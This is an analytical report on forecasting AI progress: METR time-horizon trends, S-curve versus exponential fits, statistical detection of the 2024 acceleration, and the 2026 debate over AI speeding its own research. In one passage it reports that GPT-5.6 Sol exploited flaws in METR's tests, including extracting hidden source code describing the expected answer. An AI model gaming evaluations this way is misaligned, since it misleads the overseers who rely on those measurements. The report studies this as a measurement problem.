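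A structural model needs to track the supply of checkable tasks for reinforcement learning separately from pretraining data, because reinforcement learning can raise capability without lowering pretraining loss. Companies add to this supply by building practice environments, and the value of the tasks depends on how well skills learned on them transfer to other work.

Most of the necessary data are missing. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* tested models on at most 6 billion unique tokens, 1/2,500 the size of Llama 3's training set, and the value of repeated text may differ at larger scales. Spending on practice environments is just as poorly documented. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites an estimate that the six largest Chinese labs pay American data-labelling firms about $500 million a year, but gives no separate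 figure for environments. A modeller in 2022 knew even less about s, and a forecast that allowed for every value in the table could not have given a latest date.

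## The length of tasks AI can complete: exponential or S-curve

The best-known chart of AI capability comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It plots each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon grew exponentially for years. In February 2026, three researchers fitted an S-curve to the same data and found that growth had passed its inflection point. Later models have since provided data to test that claim.

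### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives AI models self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a program can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, and that a task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. For the other tasks METR relies on estimates. It then runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

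p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is 50%. METR fits this curve, which is logistic in the logarithm of task length, for each model. It is separate from the disputed S-curve, which describes how h grows over time.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. So a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. The horizon also does not measure how long a model works.

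METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon h against release date. In March 2025 it reported that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The doubling time over the whole period was still 196 days, but for models released since 2023 it fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the measured pace of progress depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

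### An S-curve with its inflection point in the past

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* uses METR's original time-horizon estimates for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Ge and colleagues' best-fitting S-curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error is 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. With horizons in minutes, the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes.

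Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their S-curve only on the data they used to fit it. They say that continued exponential growth is plausible, and that they want to show how fragile existing forecasts are rather than make a firm forecast of their own. They also warn that comparing the S-curve's errors with those of METR's line is unfair, because the S-curve is fitted to minimise squared errors in minutes and the line to minimise squared errors in logarithms. With squared errors in minutes, a 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 minutes) counts about 1,000 times as much as a 10% error on the first GPT-4 (5.4 minutes), so the S-curve's good score mostly reflects its fit to the last few models.

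The version for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract still includes the caveat that the paper is not a rigorous forecast.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the maximum horizon implied by the fit is twice the horizon on the inflection date. METR's old estimates were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. Interpolating between them gives 103 minutes on 6 June, the inflection date, and therefore a ceiling of about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours. The table compares later models with that ceiling.

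| Model | Date METR added it | Horizon in hours | Interval in hours | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 | 1.8–21 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 | 5–66 | 3.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 16 or more | 8.5–55 | At least 4.7 |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from the old tasks and the other two from the new ones, which gave higher results for recent models. But the S-curve's forecast of a plateau was still wrong, because raising its ceiling by 55%, as much as the new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon, would put it at 5.3 hours, well below the bottom of the interval for Mythos Preview.

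METR had published the Opus 4.5 estimate seven weeks before the date on the paper. The estimate would have changed the fit, but it didn't refute the S-curve, because its wide interval included the ceiling. A logistic curve fitted to the record-setting models in METR's table of old estimates has a ceiling of about 3.5 hours without Opus 4.5, and no finite ceiling with it. METR gives this kind of instability as a reason for not fitting logistic curves.

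The forecast from the exponential with a seven-month doubling time was also too low. Starting from o3's 121 minutes on the new tasks, it gives about 8 hours for May 2026, just below the interval for Mythos Preview. The trend with a 131-day doubling time, which METR had published in January, gives about 16 hours.

### Multiplying S-curves

Ge and colleagues also built a model with two causes of growth:

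horizon = c × base × (1 + g × reasoning)

Base capability and reasoning each follow a logistic curve over time, and c and g are constants. The reasoning term applies only to models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, beginning with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Base capability and reasoning are multiplied because reasoning greatly improves a strong base model but is of little use to a weak one.

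A theorem in the paper describes what such a product can look like. It multiplies k logistic curves, each with a ceiling of 1, whose inflection points are evenly spaced at α, 2α and so on up to kα:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and α is at least 2

Before the first inflection point, every factor grows almost exponentially, so the product grows roughly as e^(kx). The factors then flatten one at a time while the others keep growing, and the product levels off only after the last inflection point. Steady growth can therefore depend on a series of technologies, and it ends if no new one arrives.

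However, the theorem does not show that growth stays exponential until the end. Each factor lowers the growth rate by about 1 as it flattens. For the product of three curves with inflection points at times 4, 8 and 12, the growth rate is 3.0 at time 0, 2.5 at time 4, 1.5 at time 8 and 0.5 at time 12. On a logarithmic chart, this product bends downwards for most of the growth period, whereas METR's trend became steeper. The fitted model can become steeper because its reasoning factor stays at 1 until reasoning begins to improve, but the theorem doesn't cover factors of that form.

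When fitted to METR's data, the two-part model puts the inflection point for base capability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. Its squared error is 204, lower than the exponential's but much higher than the simple S-curve's. Its forecast stays close to METR's seven-month exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

This forecast was better than the simple S-curve's because it allowed growth to continue into 2026, but it was still too low. Starting from o3's old estimate, the exponential it tracked gives a horizon of about 7 hours for early June 2026. In the model, reasoning was then at half its ceiling, so further gains in reasoning could at most double the horizon, to 14 hours. Base capability was past half its own ceiling and could add less than another doubling, so the model's upper limit was about 27 hours. By November, METR's estimates had reached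 about a working week.

Base capability may not have flattened either. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at roughly 15 to 40 minutes when the model doesn't write out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. The new figure is rough, because the model solved nearly all of their tasks, and those tasks differ from METR's.

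### Too few long tasks

To measure a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. By 2026 it had very few. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. None takes more than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Since May 2026, METR has labelled estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

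A chart usually flattens when the measurement behind it saturates. METR's chart kept rising because the fitted success curve extends beyond the longest task, but its estimates became less precise and began to depend on results that should hardly affect them.

A hypothetical model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and 60% of eight-hour tasks. A curve through those two points reaches 50% at 12.8 hours. If the model improves to 98% on the one-hour tasks and nothing else changes, the curve becomes steeper and reaches 50% at 10.2 hours. Its measured 50% horizon falls by a fifth even though the model has improved. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, rises from 2.6 to 4.5 hours.

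In March 2026 METR found the same effect in its data for Claude Opus 4.6, and tested other choices that analysts could reasonably make.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6, in hours |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12.0 |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7.6 |
| Tasks with public solutions left out | 7.2 |

Combining the last two changes gives 5.3 hours. METR considers the correction for task lengths very uncertain. Most of its alternatives stayed within the original interval, but nearly all of them lowered the estimate, so the true horizon was probably below 12 hours. Every version of the estimate was above the 3.4-hour ceiling.

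This uncertainty makes a change of pace hard to detect. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier, and nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the jump was a statistical artefact (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Readers of the essay *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon stayed on the earlier trend, which suggests that noise caused part of the jump.

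Cheating also made the time horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

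### An uneven scale

Even with enough tasks, the time a task takes humans may be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI models on all 228 tasks. On their curve, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

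Their curve also predicted results better on tasks left out of the fit, by all 12 measures they used. Most of the gain came from models of the GPT-4 generation, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes.

The flat stretch can look like a regime change. If doubling the task length takes a third as much extra ability there as elsewhere, the horizon of steadily improving models will double three times as fast. A steep stretch would look like a slowdown. Nguyen and Fithian warn that tasks longer than a day may include either kind of stretch, so adding longer tasks to METR's chart could introduce new bends unrelated to the pace of progress.

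They do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted their direct estimates of each model's ability on a suitably rescaled axis, the result almost matched METR's chart. The uneven scale distorts part of the trend but doesn't explain all of it.

### The latest measurements

METR published new estimates on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach a working month after about seven more months, well within METR's original five-year forecast.

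The update also contradicts, so far, a forecast that growth would slow. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* argued that the fast pace came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which would soon take up a large share of AI companies' compute and could not keep growing so quickly. It expected growth to slow in 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling in 2027. Like a structural model, the forecast gives a cause and a date. The slowdown did not come in 2026, but the date for a full return to the old pace has not yet passed.

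The new estimates include longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

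Horizons are also shorter in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete its own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If each group of tasks is assigned the geometric midpoint of its range, 2.8 or 5.7 hours, METR's formula gives a rough horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon doubled about every five months but remained a small fraction of a working week. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* points out a similar gap at 80% success and argues that forecasts based on METR's chart are moving further from real work.

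These figures provide little evidence of an S-curve, since both measures grew quickly throughout 2026. But they do show that a horizon measured on tidy, automatically scored tasks is a poor guide to how much ordinary work AI can do.

### How long an unexplained trend should last

The most prominent reply to Ge and colleagues is Scott Alexander's essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential eventually levels off, but objects that this doesn't tell forecasters when it will happen, and that they too often assume it is happening now. He cites the failed solar projections, the METR chart, and the United Nations' repeated projections that falling birth rates would level off. These examples show that premature forecasts of saturation are common, but he selected them for that purpose, and processor clock speeds would have shown the opposite error of expecting growth to continue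 when it was about to level off.

Alexander's next premise is that the best way to predict when growth will slow is to understand what will slow it. For example, an engineer could have calculated the top speed of ramjet aircraft, and an economist could have predicted that no government would pay for the next technology. He thinks AI forecasters have only part of this knowledge, because they can estimate the growth of data centres but not how long researchers will keep finding new methods or whether scaling laws will continue to hold.

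For a trend that nobody understands, he proposes a default known as Lindy's law: it will last about as long again as it has already lasted. The rule follows from assuming that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend has age a and total length T, then a/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The chance that the trend lasts at least s more years is the chance that a/T is at most a/(a + s), so

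chance of ending within s years = s/(a + s)

Alexander dates the trend in AI from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. The formula then gives a 2/9 (22%) chance that the trend ends within two years and an even chance that it lasts at least seven more. Seven years is the median remaining time, though Alexander calls it the average. The average is infinite, because the probability of very long survival falls too slowly under this formula. The 90% interval for the remaining time runs from about four months to 133 years.

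He concludes that anyone who says AI will never reach a particular level should either present a model of what will stop it or explain why they reject the default. This is reasonable, but it applies equally to people who say AI will reach that level. Under the rule, the odds are even that the trend ends before 2033.

Some earlier trends offer a rough test of the rule.

| Trend and date of forecast | Age in years | Years it had left | Chance the rule gave of ending that soon |
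|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of American oil production, 1956 | 97 | 14 | 13% |
| Growth of processor clock speeds, 2001 | 15 | 4 | 21% |
| Flat electricity use of American data centres, 2016 | 6 | 1 | 14% |
| Training compute doubling every 3.4 months, 2018 | 6 | 0 | 0% |

If the rule were well calibrated, about half of these chances would be above 50%, but all four trends ended sooner than the median. The test is biased against the rule, though, because these trends are well known for having ended. A fair sample would include some that are still running.

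The test also shows a weakness in the assumption that forecasts are made at a random moment in a trend's life. People tend to ask how long a trend will last once it has become famous or expensive, which may be late in its life. When forecasts are spread evenly over a trend's life, the rule works by construction, since half of them fall in the first half.

The answer also depends on which trend a forecaster counts, and the rule doesn't determine that choice. In spring 2026, the rule gave an 18% chance of an end within two years for a trend that began in 2017, another date Alexander mentions. The chance was 40% for METR's faster trend since 2023 and more than 50% for progress since the first reasoning models. The seven-month doubling had arguably ended before METR published it, though rapid improvement continued.

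Forecasters also know more than the rule assumes. If the 131-day doubling continued for seven years from a horizon of 16 hours, AI would be completing tasks that take a person about 6,000 working years. Long before then, spending on chips would reach the size of the world economy if it kept growing at its recent pace. This is a reason to depart from the default, but it isn't enough to date a slowdown, because better methods could replace extra compute.

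Lindy's law cannot be used to predict a regime change either. Each year that a trend survives adds a year to its expected remaining life, so the predicted remaining life is longest just before the trend ends. But a process that is using up a finite resource becomes more likely to slow as it ages.

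## The acceleration of AI progress in 2024: finding a break in a trend

A forecaster who cannot predict a regime change can still try to notice it soon after it happens. In 2024 AI progress sped up on several measures, including METR's time horizon. Statistical fits place the change in the spring of that year, but the first published hint came almost a year later, and strong evidence did not appear until the end of 2025.

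### Fitting a line with a bend

The usual search compares two descriptions of the data. One is a straight line, and the other is a line that bends once, at an unknown date τ (tau):

y = a + bt + d × max(0, t − τ)

The slope is b before the bend and b + d after it. The analyst fits a, b and d for each of many candidate bend dates and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared errors (RSS).

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it can set d to zero. Analysts therefore charge it for its extra parameters, using the Akaike or the Bayesian information criterion:

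AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of data points and k is the number of parameters, and the model with the lower value is preferred. The straight line has two parameters and the bent line has four, because the date of the bend counts as a parameter. With 17 data points, the bent line's squared error must be at least 21% lower than the straight line's to give a lower AIC, and at least 28% lower to give a lower BIC.

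Two older methods are standard in economics. The Chow test (1960) checks whether separate regressions before and after a date chosen in advance fit significantly better than a single regression. The Bai-Perron method (1998) detects multiple breaks at unknown dates, using significance thresholds adjusted for the search over possible dates.

Allowing for the search over break dates matters because searching produces false alarms. If a trend is steady, a test at the 5% level on one date gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If tests on ten dates were independent, at least one would give a false alarm about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Tests on neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true rate is lower. But an analyst who picks the most striking bend and then tests it as if the date had been fixed beforehand will still get a false alarm more than 5% of the time.

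Scarce data cause the opposite problem. Suppose that m new models a year set a record, that their scores scatter around the trend by σ, and that the slope changes by δ. Even if the analyst knows the old trend and the date of the change exactly, the estimated change is only twice its standard error after

T = (12σ²/(mδ²))^(1/3) years

With seven records a year, a scatter of 3 points and a change in slope of 7 points a year, the wait T before the break can be detected is about eight months. Doubling the scatter lengthens the wait by 59%. Halving the wait would take eight times as many models a year.

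### One scale for many benchmarks

A search for a bend also needs a long series, and most AI benchmarks saturate within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one series. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates as new models appear. It assumes that

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

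Suppose two invented tests both have α = 1. A model that scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one is one unit above the easy test's difficulty and one unit below the hard test's, so the tests are two units apart. A newer model that scores 73% on the hard test is therefore three units above the easy one, where the formula predicts a score of 95%. The easy test has almost no room to show further progress, but the common scale can still measure it as long as someone adds harder tests.

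Ho and colleagues fitted this model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models. It uses no data on dates or computing power, so it has no built-in trend. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

A single capability score doesn't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall capability implied, while several Claude models did worse on a benchmark that uses images. Labs might also train for the tests they advertise, which would inflate estimates of recent progress. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks that labs report with similar ones that they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to less than three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant.

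Past scores can also change, because Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds data. GPT-4 scored 126 in the September 2026 version but 122 in the November 2026 version, which is the one Globaia charts.

### Detecting an acceleration in simulated data

To test how quickly this index would show an acceleration, Ho and colleagues simulated one. They created artificial models whose capability rose at a steady rate, then at two, four or eight times that rate, and gave them noisy scores on artificial benchmarks. They then estimated the capabilities from the scores, fitted a bent line to the leading models, and counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set ratio.

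With moderate noise, the method detected a twofold acceleration across all models within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on the delay. Raising it from 0.5 to 4 times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average, close to the fourfold increase that the formula for T predicts (8^(2/3) = 4). Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

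In the simulations, the size of the acceleration had little effect on how soon it was detected, although by the formula an eightfold acceleration should show up much sooner than a twofold one. This may be because the artificial benchmarks kept getting harder at the old pace, and the simulation discarded scores below 5% or above 95%. Models that improved very fast would soon have had few usable scores left.

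The method detects accelerations quickly but also produces many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, it wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If one period in five contained a real acceleration and the method detected all of them, about 60% of its alarms would still be false. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to prompt further investigation and combining it with other evidence.

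On the real data, the method placed a break in April 2024. Capability grew by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 afterwards, a ratio of 1.95. The method's threshold was 2, so this did not count as a detection. A threshold equal to the change an analyst is looking for will miss many real cases, because estimates of a true doubling fall on both sides of 2. Lowering the threshold would have detected this break but raised the false-alarm rate further.

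### A break dated 20 months before its publication

Epoch AI ran a similar search on a longer version of the index, from December 2021 to December 2025. Only 17 of its 149 models had set a record. The best fit among 5,000 candidate dates put the break at 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. Compared with a single straight line, adding the bend removed about 42% of the squared error and lowered both AIC (from 48.8 to 43.6) and BIC (from 50.4 to 47.0).

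To see how much this depended on individual models, Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times. The bent line had the better AIC in 90% of the samples and the better BIC in about 80%. The 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and for its date from March 2023 to August 2024. The evidence for some acceleration was therefore much stronger than the evidence for its size or date.

Ho and colleagues published their result in December 2025, 20 months after the break. In March 2025, 11 months after the break, METR's original paper on time horizons had noted a possible change in the doubling time from seven months to four. Both delays are much longer than the two- to three-month delays in the simulations.

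Better software would not have closed the gap. Epoch AI's published scores let us repeat the test as of earlier dates, using only the models released by then. The table fixes the bend at 8 April 2024 and gives the chance that random scatter around a straight line would produce a bend at least as strong. The last column roughly corrects for the search for the bend's date by treating it as five independent tests.

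| Data up to | Record-setting models | Chance, date known in advance | Chance, allowing for the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 11 | 15% | 56% |
| April 2025 | 13 | 5% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 15 | 1.3% | 6% |
| November 2025 | 17 | 0.7% | 3% |

An analyst who had to search for the date of the break would not have had convincing evidence until the second half of 2025. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it uses scores from the later index, which draws on benchmarks that did not exist in 2024. The main difficulty was estimating the old trend, since only six record-setting models came before the break and four of those date from a single winter. By contrast, the simulated acceleration in Ho and colleagues' example came in 2027, after seven years of steady progress.

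The estimated date is also a poor guide to the cause. The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on 12 September 2024. That was five months after the estimated break and three weeks after the end of its 90% interval, yet many analysts attribute the acceleration to reasoning models.

The shape of the fitted line can explain the mismatch. A bent line has no gap at the bend, so it cannot represent a sudden jump. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to record-setting reasoning models, which improved by 14 points a year, and a second line to other leading models, which improved by 6 points a year. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already almost 5 points above the other. The two lines cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards. A fit that must join them will therefore place the bend months before the first reasoning model,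 even if nothing changed until September 2024.

### Eight curves and four measures

A bend must also be tested against smooth curves that accelerate gradually, which Epoch AI's first search left out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested eight curves on four measures of progress: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

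The simplest curve was a single straight line. Another used a separate line for reasoning models, and a third added a bend only if BIC favoured it. The other five accelerated smoothly. The one with the slowest acceleration added a logarithmic term to a straight line, and the one with the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

Epoch AI judged the curves by the accuracy of their forecasts rather than their fit to past data. For the capabilities index, it first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured the error of its predictions for later models. It then added the next data point, refitted the curve and repeated the process to the end of the series. This expanding-window test measured errors at several forecast horizons, up to 12 months ahead. Epoch AI had chosen six months as the main horizon before comparing results.

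The separate lines forecast best on three measures. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. This result held when Epoch AI used named releases instead of record-setting ones, and when it used daily values, which prevent a busier release schedule from looking like faster progress. But several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures. The test therefore showed that progress had sped up, but not whether it had switched to a new steady rate or was still accelerating.

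WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line forecast it best. Its tasks allow a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning, so other abilities may have improved less.

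The winning fit combines curve fitting with some structural modelling. It extends a line within each group, but the groups are based on how developers built the models, which cannot be learned from the scores alone. The method still leaves out most of a structural model, since it does not calculate the 14 points a year from the amount of training or computing power behind them.

Knowing the cause could have given an earlier warning. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, when the trend line for other models was at 134.3 and the top of its 90% interval was 139.2. An analyst who already saw o1 as a new kind of system would have had good reason to start a second trend then, a year before the statistical search produced a clear result. However, one high score can be a fluke, and the interval uses data up to February 2025.

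The separate lines look better in hindsight than they would have been in use. In June 2024, when the test begins, nobody could have fitted the second line because there were no reasoning models. The expanding window keeps later scores out of each fit, but Epoch AI chose the curves in 2026, already knowing which of the many changes of 2024 had turned out to matter. The division between reasoning models and other models is also imprecise, because developers began using more computing power to answer questions and more reinforcement learning in the same few months.

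Models released after the study give a fairer test. A line fitted to the record-setting reasoning models up to March 2026 predicts a score of 159.4 for 23 April and 161.1 for 9 June. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, which set records on those dates, scored 161.7 and 162.5. The line for other models reaches only about 144 by June. The 2024 change therefore lasted, and forecasters who recognised it by early 2026 could predict the next few months quite well.

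### Whether progress sped up again in 2026

By then analysts were already debating a second acceleration. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, two months after its previous flagship. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the evidence for an acceleration depended on which capabilities index was used. Mythos represented about six months' worth of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the index, but outside estimates put it close to the existing trend on Epoch AI's version. His best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics.

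Todd considered four explanations. Mythos could be a fluke or reflect Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Anthropic could have made an unusually large, unrepeatable increase in training compute, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor. AI could be learning general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, that carry over to much longer tasks. Or AI could be making Anthropic's researchers so productive that AI progress had begun to speed itself up. He thought the first two were the most plausible.

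Todd's main objection to the feedback explanation was that the likely speed-up was too small. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the figure at about 1.6. Research also needs computing power, which AI assistance does not increase, so Todd calculated that a 1.6-fold gain would speed up progress only about 1.2-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also calls a fourfold gain very unlikely, at least if it means AI helps as much as every employee doing all their work four times as fast.

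The combined revenue of several companies can accelerate even if each company grows at a constant rate. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company grows 3.5-fold a year and another, starting with 10% of the total, grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. A search for a break could detect this acceleration in the total. Todd noted, however, that Anthropic's own growth had also jumped in the first three months of 2026.

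He proposed checking whether the next one or two major models were above the trend on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 were 1.6 and 0.5 points above it, well inside the 90% interval. By mid-August no later model had beaten Fable 5, so the record was 2 points below the trend. An analyst with only this index would have concluded that the pace of 2024 was continuing.

METR reached a different conclusion in November 2026, after examining internal data at Anthropic for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The rate rose from about 15 points a year on Anthropic's index to 29. After also allowing for doubts about the index, METR considered a speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times possible.

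Part of the disagreement with Epoch AI comes from the choice of models. METR included several that Anthropic had not released, and without the newest of them the estimate was about 1.7. Including models from other labs lowers it to 1.4. Globaia reports that this lower figure may be closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and has since caught up, but may be too low if other labs had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks.

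METR's findings weaken two of Todd's explanations. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and several later models also had strong results, so Mythos was probably not a fluke. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, although other causes had probably been important in late 2025. Todd may therefore have been right to doubt the feedback explanation in the spring, even if feedback had become the main cause by the autumn.

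Outsiders cannot check this properly. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but he has seen the same private data and works for the company under review.

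The acceleration surprised people who reason from causes as well as those who extend trends. thezvi notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026. In August, the AI Futures Project's forecasters, who model how AI speeds up its own development, had each put the probability of a pace as fast as METR's estimate at less than 4%.

A year of data is also too short to show what kind of change took place. If only public models count, thezvi considers it defensible to say that capability jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. Suppose the index jumps by 7 points and then rises by 15 a year, as before. After six months it has gained 14.5 points, the same as if it had risen by 29 a year from the start. After a year, the gain is 22 points with the jump and 29 with the faster rate, a difference about twice the usual scatter. The difference reaches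 14 points only after 18 months.

The latest score on Epoch AI's index does not resolve the question. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, near the top of the 90% interval that Epoch AI had projected in September, but Epoch AI had since refitted the index. Only the two fixed points, 130 and 150, allow a comparison on the new scale. The record rose from 130 to 150 in under 14 months, or 17.7 points a year, and then from 150 to 174 in 15 months, or about 19 points a year. The increase in pace is small, but the earlier pace was hard to match because it included the one-time jump from reasoning models.

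## Forecasting AI capability from its inputs

Capability scores can show that AI progress has sped up, but not whether the new pace will last. Some forecasters therefore calculate capability from its inputs, chiefly computing power, research and money. Their models differ most in how much they assume improvements in AI speed up the research that produces the next generation.

### From compute to time horizon

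Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to METR's time horizon if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon and C is training compute. A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when better methods halve the compute needed for a given result. E is the compute researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much it helps to run more experiments, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The economist Charles Jones introduced this kind of equation in 1995 to model innovation in general.

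Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate is steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Growth here means the continuous rate, which is ln 4 for a quantity that quadruples every year. Now let γ (gamma) be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute, A × C, rises by 1%:

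growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

If training compute and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, this becomes

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

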